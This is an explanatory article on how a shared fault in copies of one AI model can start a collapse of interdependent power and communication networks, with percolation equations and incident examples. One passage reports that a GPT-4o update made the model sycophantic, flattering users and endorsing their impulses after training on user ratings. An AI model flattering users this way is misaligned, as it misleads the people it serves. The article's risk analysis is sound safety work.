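# When every copy of an AI model fails at once: common-mode failure as the starting damage in cascade models

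## What cascade models assume about the first failures

A cascading failure spreads through a system because its parts rely on one another. Engineers and physicists study such failures in electricity grids, communication systems and water supply with cascade models. These are simplified networks in which some units stop working and fixed rules determine which others stop next. Every cascade model needs a set of units that fail first, and modelers usually pick them at random. A common-mode failure starts a cascade differently, with one shared cause disabling many units at once. This matters wherever copies of a single AI model control many units of an infrastructure, because a flaw in one copy is a flaw in all of them.

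Suppose each substation in an electricity grid is paired with one unit of the communication network that controls the grid. The unit sends switching commands to the substation and draws its power from the substation. Copies of one AI model control 40% of these pairs. The supplier sends out a faulty update, and every copy installs it and stops. Each network has then lost 40% of its units before any cascade begins. If each unit has on average four links to others in its own network, the standard model of such paired systems predicts that the remaining 60% will stop too. If the grid did not depend on its communication network, the same loss would leave more than half of the grid running.

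### One random network

Cascade models reduce infrastructure to nodes and links. A node is one unit, such as a substation, router or pumping station, and a link joins two nodes that exchange something, such as current or data. The mean degree, k, is the average number of links per node inside one network. When nodes fail, the network breaks into pieces. The largest piece is called the giant component if its share of all nodes stays above some fixed level however large the network is. The models treat nodes outside it as not working, since a router cut off from the rest of the network can exchange data with very few others. The initial damage is the share of nodes that stop before any cascade begins, and the surviving share, p, is one minus the initial damage. In the case above, p is 0.6.

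Percolation theory relates p to the giant component. *Percolation on complex networks* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduces it with the example of a porous stone under water, where water reaches the core only if enough neighbouring pores connect to form a path. For infrastructure, the question is instead how an intact network breaks apart.

The simplest case is a random network of the kind that the mathematicians Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi studied, with links laid between pairs of nodes by chance. Let P be the share of all nodes that lie in the giant component. A node belongs to it if the node survived the initial damage, which has probability p, and if at least one of its links leads to another member. The number of such links averages kP and follows a Poisson distribution, so the chance that a node has none is e^(−kP). Hence

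P = p(1 − e^(−kP)).

When P is small, the right-hand side is close to pkP, so a solution above zero exists only if pk is greater than 1. The critical threshold, p_c, is the surviving share below which the giant component vanishes. For a single random network, it is 1/k. With k = 4, random failure has to remove 75% of the nodes to eliminate the giant component. As p approaches 0.25 from above, P shrinks to zero without a jump.

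### Two networks that need each other

A single-network model does not fit power and communication systems, because each fails without the other. In 2004 a broken pipe flooded a telecommunications node in Rome, and among the consequences, the power distributor ACEA lost its remote monitoring and control (Stergiopoulos, Kotzanikolaou and colleagues, 2016, *Time-based critical infrastructure dependency analysis for large-scale and cross-sectoral failures*). Much of the later work on such systems builds on the model in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009).

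The model has two networks, A and B, with the same number of nodes. A dependency link joins each node in A to exactly one partner in B, so if either node stops working, the other does too. The links inside A are independent of the links inside B, so two neighbours in A almost never have partners that are neighbours in B.

1. A share 1 − p of the nodes in A fails at random, and their partners in B stop with them.
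2. The failures break A into pieces. Every node outside the giant component of A stops, and so does its partner in B.
3. B has now lost more nodes than in the first step, and it breaks up in its turn. Nodes outside the giant component of B stop and take their partners in A with them.
4. A breaks up further, then B, and so on, until a round claims no more nodes.

*Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) reduces the process to two rules. Under the internal rule, a node fails if it is outside the giant component of its own network, and under the external rule, it fails if its partner has failed. The nodes that survive both rules form the mutual giant component, the only part of the system that still works. The cascade size is the share of nodes not working at the end.

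Buldyrev and colleagues follow the cascade stage by stage. Because their formulas assume that A and B are wired independently, the nodes that survive the break-up of A correspond to a random selection of the nodes in B. Each stage is then equivalent to a fresh random removal, somewhat larger than the last. In the opening case, with p = 0.6 and k = 4, the formulas give 52.7% of the nodes in each network still working after the first break-up, 43.4% after the second and 39.1% after the third. The losses shrink to about one and a half percentage points per stage around the eighth stage, when some 30% of nodes remain, then grow again until no nodes are left after the fifteenth.

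The pause in the middle is typical of cascades near the threshold. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, 2010), a review of the early results, shows it in simulations with 128,000 nodes, where the share of working nodes stays on a plateau for many stages and then drops suddenly to zero. According to *Dynamics of critical cascades in interdependent networks* (2025), each failing node at the critical point brings down one other on average, so for a while the cascade neither dies out nor speeds up. An operator who watched only the number of failures per stage could mistake this for recovery.

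The end state does not require the stages. A node works at the end if it survived the initial damage, has a link to the mutual giant component in its own network, and has a partner with such a link in the other network. For two random networks of equal mean degree this gives

P = p(1 − e^(−kP))²,

where P is now the share of nodes in the mutual giant component. Gao, Buldyrev and colleagues (2010), in *Robustness of a Network of Networks*, prove the general form for n random networks, with n in place of the exponent 2 as long as the dependency links form no closed loops. Setting n = 1 returns the equation for a single network.

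The square changes the way the system fails. For small P the right-hand side is now close to pk²P², which is smaller than P itself once P is small enough. A tiny mutual giant component therefore cannot sustain itself, whatever the value of p. Plotted against P, the right-hand side is an S-shaped curve, and working states are the points where it meets the straight line of slope one. As p falls, the curve sinks until it only touches the line, and below that value the two meet nowhere except at zero. The point of contact fixes the threshold. Buldyrev and colleagues calculate it as

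p_c = 2.4554/k,

and the mutual giant component at that point still holds a share 1.2564/k of the nodes. Below it, the share is zero.

With k = 4 the threshold is p_c = 0.614, so losing more than 38.6% of the nodes at random destroys everything. Solving the two equations for k = 4 gives these shares of nodes still working:

| Initial damage | One network | Two interdependent networks |
|---|---|---|
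| 30% | 64.7% | 55.8% |
| 35% | 58.8% | 46.0% |
| 38% | 55.2% | 36.9% |
| 39% | 54.0% | 0 |
| 40% | 52.7% | 0 |

When the initial damage rises from 38% to 39%, the interdependent pair loses everything it had left. Networks with fewer links are even more fragile. Gao and colleagues find that if k, the average number of links per node, is below 2.4554, the system collapses when a single node fails.

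The figure 0.614 is a property of one idealised system, not of any real grid. Havlin and colleagues consider networks in which only some nodes have a partner, for instance because some communication servers have emergency power. These networks withstand more damage, and when the dependence is weak enough they decline smoothly instead of collapsing suddenly. The distribution of links also matters. A single network with a few very well-connected nodes tolerates random failure better than one with evenly spread links. Buldyrev and colleagues found the reverse for interdependent pairs, since a well-connected node in one network may have a poorly connected partner in the other.

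The mechanism has some physical support. Havlin and colleagues describe a run of the model on a map of the Italian power network and the communication network that controls it, the systems involved in the blackout of 28 September 2003. In the simulation, the failure of one power station switched off four servers, three more servers lost their connection to the main communication network, and shutdowns spread back and forth between the two networks until more than half of the system had shut down. The simulation used real geography, with each server assigned to the nearest station, but it does not reconstruct the blackout. *The mechanistic origin of branching-driven nucleation in abrupt phase transitions* (Xue, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that experimenters have observed the slow early stage of such cascades in layered superconductors, where heat passing between the layers acts as the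 dependency links.

### Failures that ignore one another

These models start from random removal, in which each node fails independently of the others. As a result, the failed nodes are scattered across the network without any pattern, and their number hardly varies from one trial to the next. The theory relies heavily on both consequences.

The second consequence is that the share of nodes that survive stays close to its average in a large system. If N nodes each fail independently with probability 1 − p, that share has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/N). With 10,000 pairs of nodes and a failure probability of 30%, the standard deviation is 0.46 percentage points. A system with k = 4 collapses when 38.6% fail, which is almost nineteen standard deviations above the average, so this practically never happens. With only 100 pairs, the standard deviation is 4.6 points, and there is about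 a 3% chance that 39 or more pairs fail.

Buldyrev and colleagues apply the same reasoning to finite networks. They note that near the threshold, some networks of the same size collapse and others survive, because the surviving share varies a little from one network to the next. The width of this uncertain zone shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. In an infinite network the zone disappears, and the probability that a mutual giant component exists jumps from 0 to 1 exactly at p_c. When failures are independent and the network is large, the initial damage is practically fixed, so researchers can plot the outcome against p and speak of a threshold without asking how likely each value of p is.

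Assuming that failures are independent is reasonable for worn bearings in pumps that different people maintain in different towns, but poor for the control nodes in the opening case. There the AI model runs 40% of the pairs, and an update breaks either all of its copies or none. The initial damage from an update is therefore either 40% or zero, however large the network is, so the average damage is no longer enough to determine the probability of collapse.

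The rules of the cascade can stay the same. If the copies sit at randomly scattered nodes, a faulty update that disables 40% of the pairs leaves the same network behind as a random removal of 40%, and the equation applies with p = 0.6. The model doesn't depend on what caused the first removal, which Buldyrev and colleagues call an "attack" in some places and a failure in others. The analyst does need a different way to arrive at p. The equation becomes inaccurate only if the copies occupy particular positions, such as the best-connected nodes or one region.

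Cascade models don't have to assume that initial failures are independent. Li and colleagues say that network scientists widely use "dependent percolation", in which the state of one node may depend on the state of others, to study spreading processes and cascades. In that work the dependence is usually between the nodes. Bianconi (2017), in *Rare events and discontinuous percolation transitions*, objects to the focus on the typical response of an infinite network, because real networks are finite and their damage fluctuates. Bianconi shows that some rare configurations of the initial damage cause sudden collapse even in a single network, where typical random damage causes a gradual decline. This is closer to the problem of a shared AI model, but a faulty update can disable 40% of the nodes in a single ordinary event, not through an unlucky draw from a random process.

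Current research still starts by removing nodes at random. Xue and colleagues study a square lattice in which each node depends on one other node within a distance r, and they remove a random share 1 − p of the nodes. In their model, the collapse becomes sudden once r reaches 8. When r is above that but well below the width of the lattice, the collapse begins in a small patch that by chance has fewer surviving nodes than its surroundings, and a hole grows outwards from there until it covers the system. The random removal sets the amount of damage and also creates the weak spot, so a different kind of initial failure could change the result in two ways.

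### Common-mode failure and its neighbours

Reliability engineers dealt with shared causes of failure long before AI, because a shared cause undermines redundancy. Two backup pumps are little use if the same flood stops both. Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, defines *common cause failures* (2015) as failures of several items that one would otherwise consider independent, all resulting from a single cause. Its entry for *common mode failure* (2014) adds that the items fail in the same manner. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), an international standard for control systems, warns against confusing the two, and its definition of common cause failure requires that the failures are "not consequences of each other".

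In a cascade model, common-mode failure is the failure of many units at once from one shared cause. The cause lies outside the network, in the sense that it does not travel along the links. Copies of one AI model with the same fault will also tend to fail in the same way because their software is identical, so common-mode and common-cause failure nearly coincide for them. The nearest precedent is in nuclear safety. *Item C-13* in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's list of generic safety issues first concerned identical components in identical or nearly identical conditions. The regulator later widened it to other multiple failures, and the wider version lists a "domino effect" separately from simultaneous failures due to a single fault.

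The domino effect is a form of contagion, in which failure passes from node to node. *The critical effect of dependency groups on the function of networks* (Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin, 2010) describes a class of models in which the state of a node depends on its neighbours, so a failing node makes its neighbours fail. Contagion needs a route and takes time, so an operator can stop it by cutting the links around the first failures, and a node with no links to the affected part is safe. A faulty update can disable two substations at opposite ends of a country in the same minute, even if no links connect them, and cutting links would not stop it. Failure can still be contagious among nodes that run the same AI model, for example when one AI system passes a harmful instruction to the next, which passes it on.

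Failures that go back and forth between networks A and B also pass from node to node, so a common-mode failure and a cascade can occur one after the other in a single event. Stergiopoulos and colleagues use an older classification of infrastructure failures that separates cascading from common-cause failures, and they extend their method to cases where both occur. In the opening case, the update causes the first 40% of the failures and the dependency links cause the remaining 60%.

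Dependency groups are easier to mistake for common-mode failure, because there too many nodes stop together. Bashan, Parshani and Havlin (2011), in *Percolation in networks composed of connectivity and dependency links*, divide a single random network into groups of s nodes, and if any member fails, the whole group fails. Companies with the same owner are their example: if one goes under, the owner may be unable to finance the rest. After random removal a group survives only if all its members do, which has probability p^s. Written as a share of all nodes, their result is

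P = p^s(1 − e^(−kP))^s.

Even small groups make a network fragile. With pairs (s = 2) and k = 4, the threshold is p_c = 0.783, so initial damage of 21.7% is enough to destroy a single network that would otherwise withstand 75%.

A cascade model should represent the common-mode failure of an AI model's copies as a separate event with its own probability, rather than treat the copies as one large dependency group, in which any single failure brings down every member. Suppose that 4,000 of 10,000 nodes run the same model and that each node has a 0.1% chance of an independent hardware fault on a given day. The chance that none of the 4,000 has a fault is 0.999 to the power of 4,000, or about 2%, so a dependency group would go down on about 98 days out of 100. In practice, a burnt-out server stops only the copy running on it, and all the copies fail together only when something they share fails.

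Networks can also become more resilient when nodes fail together, if those nodes share their links. In the model in *Group percolation in interdependent networks* (Wang, Zhou and Hu, 2018), the members of a group survive or fail together and also pool their links, as mobile devices do when they share an internet connection. A group then stays in the giant component if any of its members has a link to it. This makes the interdependent networks more resilient, although they still collapse suddenly. Copies of an AI model don't get this benefit merely by being copies, because running the same software at two substations doesn't add power lines between them.

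Three quantities are enough to represent a common-mode failure of AI models in these equations. An instance is one running copy of a model, and a model family is all the instances that run the same model, or models similar enough to share a fault. The model share, a, is the fraction of a network's nodes that one family runs. The activation fraction, φ, is the fraction of the family's instances that a given fault disables. The event probability, π, is the chance that a family-wide fault occurs in the period considered. When such a fault occurs and nothing else has failed, the initial damage is aφ, so p = 1 − aφ.

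In the opening case, a is 0.4 and φ is 1. If the instances are scattered randomly and k = 4, the equation for two networks gives a limit of φ = 0.965. A fault that disables 96% of the instances leaves about 35% of all nodes working, while one that disables 97% leaves none.

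## How one fault can disable many AI instances

Two interdependent networks with k = 4 collapse at an initial damage of 38.6%. If the model's instances are at randomly scattered nodes, the limit for the activation fraction, φ, is 38.6% divided by the model share. This limit is 96.5% for a model share of 40% and falls as the share rises.

| Model share (a) | Activation fraction (φ) at which both networks collapse |
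|---|---|
| 30% | None; φ = 100% still leaves 55.8% of nodes working |
| 40% | 96.5% |
| 50% | 77.2% |
| 60% | 64.4% |
| 80% | 48.3% |
| 100% | 38.6% |

A fault disables an instance only if it gets to the instance and the instance then stops doing its job. The reach of a fault is the share of the family's instances that it gets to, and the hit rate is the share of those instances that stop. Multiplying the two gives the activation fraction:

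φ = reach × hit rate.

Suppose a fault reaches every instance in the opening case, but one in ten keeps working. The activation fraction is then 0.9, and the initial damage is 36%. The equation for two networks gives 43.5% of nodes still working after the cascade. An instance that keeps running but acts wrongly can also do harm, which a cascade model cannot represent if it counts each node as either working or not.

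How many instances a fault disables depends mainly on its trigger, which can be a bad update, a hostile input or a condition that exposes a latent flaw.

### A latent flaw

A latent flaw is a defect in every copy of the model that has no effect until a particular condition arises. It then affects only the instances where the condition holds, so failures spread as fast as the condition does.

How many instances fail at once depends on whether the condition that triggers the fault is local or shared. A jammed sensor is a local condition. If the AI model mishandles the readings of jammed sensors, its instances fail one at a time, much as worn bearings do, and a cascade model can treat the failures as random. The date is a shared condition, so an AI model that mishandles the change to summer time fails at every node in the time zone in the same minute. Reach then jumps from zero to nearly 100%,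 and there is no rollout to halt. Only differences between the nodes limit the damage, such as some instances using a different clock or not using the time at all.

Local failures can also accumulate. Suppose each instance has a 1% chance per hour of developing the condition, independently of the others, and an affected instance stays down until someone restarts it. If nobody restarts any, 21% of the instances are down after one day, and the share passes 96.5% after about 14 days.

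Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI developer Anthropic, had a cumulative flaw of this kind. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company released a change on 26 March 2026 to make it cheaper for users to resume old sessions. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, the software was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once. Because of a bug, it kept deleting reasoning at every later turn, so the model had less and less record of why it had acted as it did. The bug affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and it persisted until those sessions ended. It got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and the company's own daily use. Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April, 15 days after the release. The slow accumulation described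 above takes about as long to cross the threshold, although an operator would notice stopped substations much sooner than users notice that an assistant is losing its earlier reasoning.

A latent flaw can also lie in the software that runs the AI model. InfoQ (2025) summarises Anthropic's account of three overlapping faults in August and September 2025. One was a latent bug in a compiler, the program that translates the model's calculations into instructions for a particular chip, and it affected requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Anthropic runs its models on several makes of chip, and each fault produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. Copies of a model on different hardware therefore share the model's own flaws but not every flaw in the software and hardware beneath it, so some faults affect only some of the copies.

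### A bad update

A bad update reaches instances as fast as the operator or supplier installs it. Suppose an update goes out to 2% of all nodes every hour and stops every instance that receives it. If the operator detects the fault and halts the rollout after six hours, 12% of the nodes are down. Two interdependent networks with k = 4 then keep 81.3% of their nodes, so the cascade adds less than seven percentage points to the initial damage. If nobody halts the rollout, the initial damage passes 38.6% after about 19 hours and both networks collapse. With a model share of 40%, the rollout would have finished about 40 minutes after the damage passed that level.

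The equation works the same way when the update spreads gradually. As long as nobody repairs a node, the final state depends only on which nodes the update has disabled, not on the order in which they stopped.

The same calculation gives a minimum length for a rollout. Let D be the time a full rollout takes and T the time until someone halts it. If T is shorter than D, the update has reached a share T/D of the instances, and the initial damage is aT/D. To keep this below 38.6%, the rollout has to last longer than aT/0.386. If the model share a is 40% and T is six hours, a rollout of six and a quarter hours is just long enough. If the model share is 80%, the rollout has to last more than twice T.

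Everything then depends on T, and developers' own accounts show that it can be long. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The update made the model markedly more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulses. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had combined several changes to the model's training, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

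The problem was clear to OpenAI by Sunday 27 April, about three days after the rollout began and two days after it was complete. Late that night the company changed the instructions that ChatGPT gives the model before every conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new problems. If T is three days, the rule above requires a rollout of at least 75 hours for a model share of 40%, but OpenAI's had ended by the second day.

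Operators often try the update on a few instances first, so that a fault reaches only those instances during the trial. This helps only if the fault shows up in the trial. OpenAI ran such a trial, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI's automated tests also looked good, since none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

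Anthropic's account of Claude Code describes two more changes of this type. On 4 March 2026 the company lowered the model's default amount of reasoning to make it respond faster. Users complained that it seemed less intelligent, and although they could change the setting, most kept the default. The company reversed the change on 7 April. On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality, but broader tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company removed the instruction on 20 April. The instruction affected three Claude models at once, so an update to something that several models share can affect more than one model family.

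Overlapping faults also slow down detection. Anthropic began to investigate in early March, but each change affected a different part of its traffic on a different schedule. Together they looked like a vague general decline, which was hard to distinguish from the usual variation in user feedback. The 2025 faults had been similarly confusing. Corrupted output began by 25 August, but Anthropic's status page entry *Model output quality* (2025) first reports on 12 September that the company has identified the causes.

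In all these cases the model kept running but gave worse answers. A fault that stops the service is much easier to notice. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2025) describes a network misconfiguration on 14 December 2025 that made the company's systems drop requests to Claude Opus 4.5 and its Sonnet models. The company reversed the change, and the disruption lasted 78 minutes.

| Change | Whom it affected | Time until the developer had reversed it |
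|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | ChatGPT users of GPT-4o | About 5 days from the start of the rollout |
| Network misconfiguration, December 2025 | Users of Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet models | 78 minutes |
| Less reasoning by default, March 2026 | Claude Code users who kept the default | 34 days |
| Repeated deletion of reasoning, March 2026 | Claude Code sessions idle for over an hour | 15 days |
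| Instruction to keep answers short, April 2026 | Claude Code users of three models | 4 days |

For a cascade model that counts only stopped nodes, a T of hours is therefore more realistic than a T of weeks. But quick detection limits the damage only if the fault spreads more slowly than people can react. The December misconfiguration hit a service that Anthropic hosts centrally. If substations depend on a hosted model, a single change at the supplier can cut them all off within minutes, and the grid operator can't halt the rollout because the supplier controls it. Copies running on computers at the substations would keep working through a network fault at the supplier, and the operator could decide when to update each one.

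### A hostile input

A hostile input is text or data that someone has prepared to make a model fail. Each instance has to receive it, so its reach depends on what the instances read. If each instance reads only the measurements of its own substation, an attacker has to get into the substations one by one, and the reach grows slowly. If all instances read the same weather service or control-centre bulletin, one delivery can reach all of them the next time they check that source. An operator can limit the reach by reducing the number of sources that instances share and by checking what comes through them.

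Many copies of one model make an attacker's task easier, because an input that works on one copy is likely to work on others. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) use "monoculture collapse" to describe AI agents built on similar models that prove vulnerable to the same inputs or situations. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025) describe this danger at the scale of a society. They define single-model systemic risk as the failure of one AI model or platform used throughout critical infrastructure, which can cause widespread, synchronized disruption. Their argument is conceptual, and they do not estimate what share of the copies would fail.

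Attackers can also time an attack for when the system is already weakened, whereas a latent flaw or a bad update coincides with such a period only by chance. In the opening case, if 5% of the node pairs, scattered at random, are already out of service for maintenance, the activation fraction needed for collapse falls from 96.5% to 88.5%.

### How alike the copies of one model behave

The hit rate depends on how similarly the copies respond to a fault that reaches them all. Copies of a language model have identical parameters, but their answers can differ because each copy has its own instructions, history and data. The software also usually picks each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much.

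In the largest experiment on this point, copies of the same model shared most of their error. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, gave 15 freely downloadable models 529 questions that called for rough estimates of quantities. Each model answered each question about 350 times, and the error was measured as the number of powers of ten by which an answer was off. Across the questions, the errors of two runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.906, against 0.591 for runs of different models. Thirty copies provided about as much information as 1.1 independent estimators. Averaging the answers of thirty copies reduced the error by a median of 1.7%, whereas averaging independent answers without a shared bias would have reduced it by 74–79%. Raising the temperature changed a team's error by about 1% at most. Three rounds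 of debate between copies removed 93% of their disagreement but left the shared error unchanged.

The correlation gives a rough estimate of the share of copies that would fail together. If copies fail with average probability q and the correlation between them is ρ, then once one copy has failed on an input, a second fails on the same input with probability q + ρ(1 − q). If q is 1% and ρ is 0.906, this is 90.7%. In the opening case, an input that reached every instance and disabled 90.7% of them would cause an initial damage of 36.3%, a little short of the threshold. But 90.7% is an average, so some inputs would disable far fewer copies and others would disable nearly all of them, pushing the system over the threshold.

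This is only an illustration, because Fortuna and Bertalanič measured errors in numerical estimates rather than machines stopping. The questions were also hard for their models, which are small by current standards. A single answer was within the right order of magnitude on only 12–34% of the questions, depending on the model.

Larger models may fail even more uniformly on simple questions. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected wrong answers to science and trivia questions from nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. For each wrong answer, they sampled 15 more answers from the same model and counted the error as self-consistent if all 16 had the same meaning. As models grew, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. A larger share of the errors in large models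 are therefore ones that every copy repeats.

Self-consistent errors are also hard to spot by comparing copies. Tan and colleagues tested a detector that treats disagreement between samples as a warning sign, on a scale where 0.5 equals guessing and 1 is perfect. On one Llama model's answers to science questions, the detector scored 0.88 for varying errors and 0.46 for self-consistent ones. An operator who relies on disagreement between instances to reveal a fault would miss the faults with the highest hit rate, and T would grow.

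Copies of a model make less consistent errors on longer tasks. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) collected at least 30 answers per question from models including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, on science questions, programming tasks and safety tests. They split each model's error into a consistent part, which comes from its typical answer, and an inconsistent part, which comes from variation around that answer. The inconsistent share grew as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Even on the same question, longer attempts varied more than shorter ones, although they were about equally accurate. Larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

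Tan and colleagues used short factual questions, so the two results are compatible. If they carry over to infrastructure, copies that make quick routine decisions would tend to fail together, and copies that reason at length about an unusual emergency would fail in more varied ways. Hägele and colleagues also averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each question. The inconsistent part of the error shrank in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the consistent part did not change. They add that averaging is often impractical when a model acts in the world, because nobody can reset the world between attempts.

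Copies of a model can give different results even without deliberate randomness. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic five times on each of 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks, with the temperature set to zero wherever the model allowed it. Small differences remain at that setting, for example because a server rounds numbers differently depending on how many requests it is handling. The study's consistency score is the average of (2s − 1)² across tasks, where s is the share of a task's five runs that succeed. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36. Consistency was low for all models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Many models also gave different results when the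 researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. On tasks like these, an input that makes one copy fail would often leave others working, both because runs vary and because operators phrase their instructions differently.

Shared instructions can make copies of a model fail together. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, tested whether one model's errors on different questions tend to occur in the same run. They did not when the model drew each answer independently, but they did when all questions in a run shared a random seed, the number that starts the random choices, or the same worked examples in the prompt. Fortuna and Bertalanič saw a related effect. Some of their runs used a different version of the prompt, and in six models the differences between runs accounted for up to 11% of the variation in the errors. Running the same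 model therefore gives two substations in different situations no reason to fail in the same hour, but sharing instructions can. An inventory of model shares should therefore record more than the name of the model. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, argue for comparing whole configurations of AI agents, including their instructions, memory and tools.

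Models with different names can also share an origin. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares two of Meta's Llama models, one of which also handles images and derives from a close relative of the other. When both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. A cascade model should count two such models as one family and add their shares together.

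### From test questions to substations

None of these experiments measured the activation fraction of AI that runs infrastructure. They counted wrong answers to questions that all copies received in the same form, but substations differ in their data and surroundings, and a wrong answer doesn't always stop a node. The incident reports are closer because they cover real deployments, but they rarely give the share of instances affected. The most precise figure, from InfoQ's summary of the 2025 faults, is that a routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. The share of instances affected could be different, since one busy customer can send thousands of requests. If 16% of the instances in the opening case had stopped, the initial damage would have been 6.4%.

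To measure φ, an operator would have to record after each fault how many instances of the family were in service, how many the fault reached and how many stopped. It could also estimate the hit rate in advance by simulating copies that each have the data and instructions of their own node, and giving them all the same input. Reid and colleagues recommend testing in stages that slowly increase exposure to possible harm, starting with simulations.

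Until such measurements exist, cascade models have to use a range for φ, and the effect of that range depends on the model share. Suppose φ is between 50% and 100%. If one family runs 40% of the nodes, the equation for two networks predicts that anywhere from 70.9% of nodes to none will still work, so the accuracy of the prediction depends on the estimate of φ. If the family runs 80% of the nodes, the equation predicts collapse for every value in the range.

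## Same average damage, different odds of collapse

The odds of collapse in the opening case depend on the event probability, π, as well as on how many instances a fault disables. Suppose the AI model runs on 40% of the node pairs and has a 10% chance of a fault that disables all its instances during a period too short for anyone to repair a node. The average initial damage is then 10% of 40%, or 4%. Ordinary hardware faults produce the same average if every pair has a 4% chance of failing independently of the others.

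In two interdependent networks with k = 4 and 10,000 pairs, independent faults disable about 400 pairs (4%) every time, with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. According to the equation for two networks, 91.0% of the nodes keep working. Collapse would require damage more than 170 standard deviations above the average.

With the shared model, nothing fails in nine periods out of ten, and 95.7% of the nodes work. (The share is below 100% even without damage because a random network always has a few nodes with no links or in small fragments.) In the tenth period, 4,000 pairs stop and the resulting cascade stops the rest. The working share averages 86.1%, but in any one period it is either 95.7% or zero.

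Until the first fault, the system with the shared model looks better, with 95.7% of its nodes working instead of 91.0%. But its past performance is a poor guide to its risk. It has a 35% chance of going ten periods without a fault, and ten such periods are compatible, at the usual 5% level, with any per-period fault probability π up to 26%.

The average can leave out even more than this. The table keeps the average initial damage at 4% and varies the model share, so a model family with a larger share has a proportionally smaller chance of a fault.

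| Model share (a) | Chance of a fault (π) | Working after a fault | Average working share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 83.8% | 90.9% |
| 20% | 20% | 70.9% | 90.7% |
| 35% | 11.4% | 46.0% | 90.0% |
| 40% | 10% | 0 | 86.1% |
| 80% | 5% | 0 | 90.9% |
| 100% | 4% | 0 | 91.9% |

In the last column, running every node on one model does slightly better on average than independent faults, which leave 91.0%. But that system loses everything one time in 25, and the average hides this. The average starting damage is held fixed only for comparison, because a model doesn't become more reliable by running at more nodes. If π stays at 10%, raising the model's share of nodes from 35% to 40% reduces the share left after a fault from 46% to zero.

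### Why a larger network does not average the fault away

Let each of N nodes fail with probability e, and let r be the correlation between the failures of any two nodes. A single node's state, counted as 1 if it fails and 0 if it doesn't, has variance e(1 − e), and two nodes have covariance r·e(1 − e). The damaged share is the sum of the N states divided by N. Its variance therefore adds up N variances and N(N − 1) covariances and divides the total by N²:

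variance of the damaged share = e(1 − e)[1/N + (1 − 1/N)r].

The average damage is e whatever the value of r, so correlation changes only the spread. As the network grows, the 1/N term vanishes and the standard deviation approaches √(e(1 − e)r), which is zero if r is zero.

In the example, two randomly chosen nodes both fail only if both run the model and the fault occurs, which has probability a²π. The covariance is a²π(1 − π), and dividing it by the variance of one node gives

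r = a(1 − π)/(1 − aπ),

or 0.375. The table shows the standard deviation of the initial damage, in percentage points, when the average is 4%.

| Pairs of nodes | r = 0 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.375 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.96 | 2.76 | 12.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.20 | 1.97 | 12.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 1.96 | 12.0 |

A correlation of 0.01 would be hard to detect in failure records, yet it makes the damage to 10,000 pairs vary about ten times as much as it would if the pairs failed independently. With correlation r, the damaged fraction of N pairs varies as much as that of N/(1 + (N − 1)r) independent pairs, a number that approaches 1/r as N grows. For 10,000 pairs, the equivalent number is 99 when r = 0.01 and fewer than three when r = 0.375. The same formula gives Fortuna and Bertalanič's figure of 1.1 independent estimators for thirty copies with a correlation of 0.906.

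The uncertain zone that Buldyrev and colleagues describe near p_c narrows in larger networks only because the spread of independent damage shrinks. When failures have a shared cause, the spread stops shrinking, so there is no longer a basis for a sharp threshold in the odds of collapse, and the chance of survival can stay well away from both 0 and 1. In the example, it is 90% for 10,000 pairs and would be 90% for ten million, so simulating a larger network doesn't make the forecast more certain.

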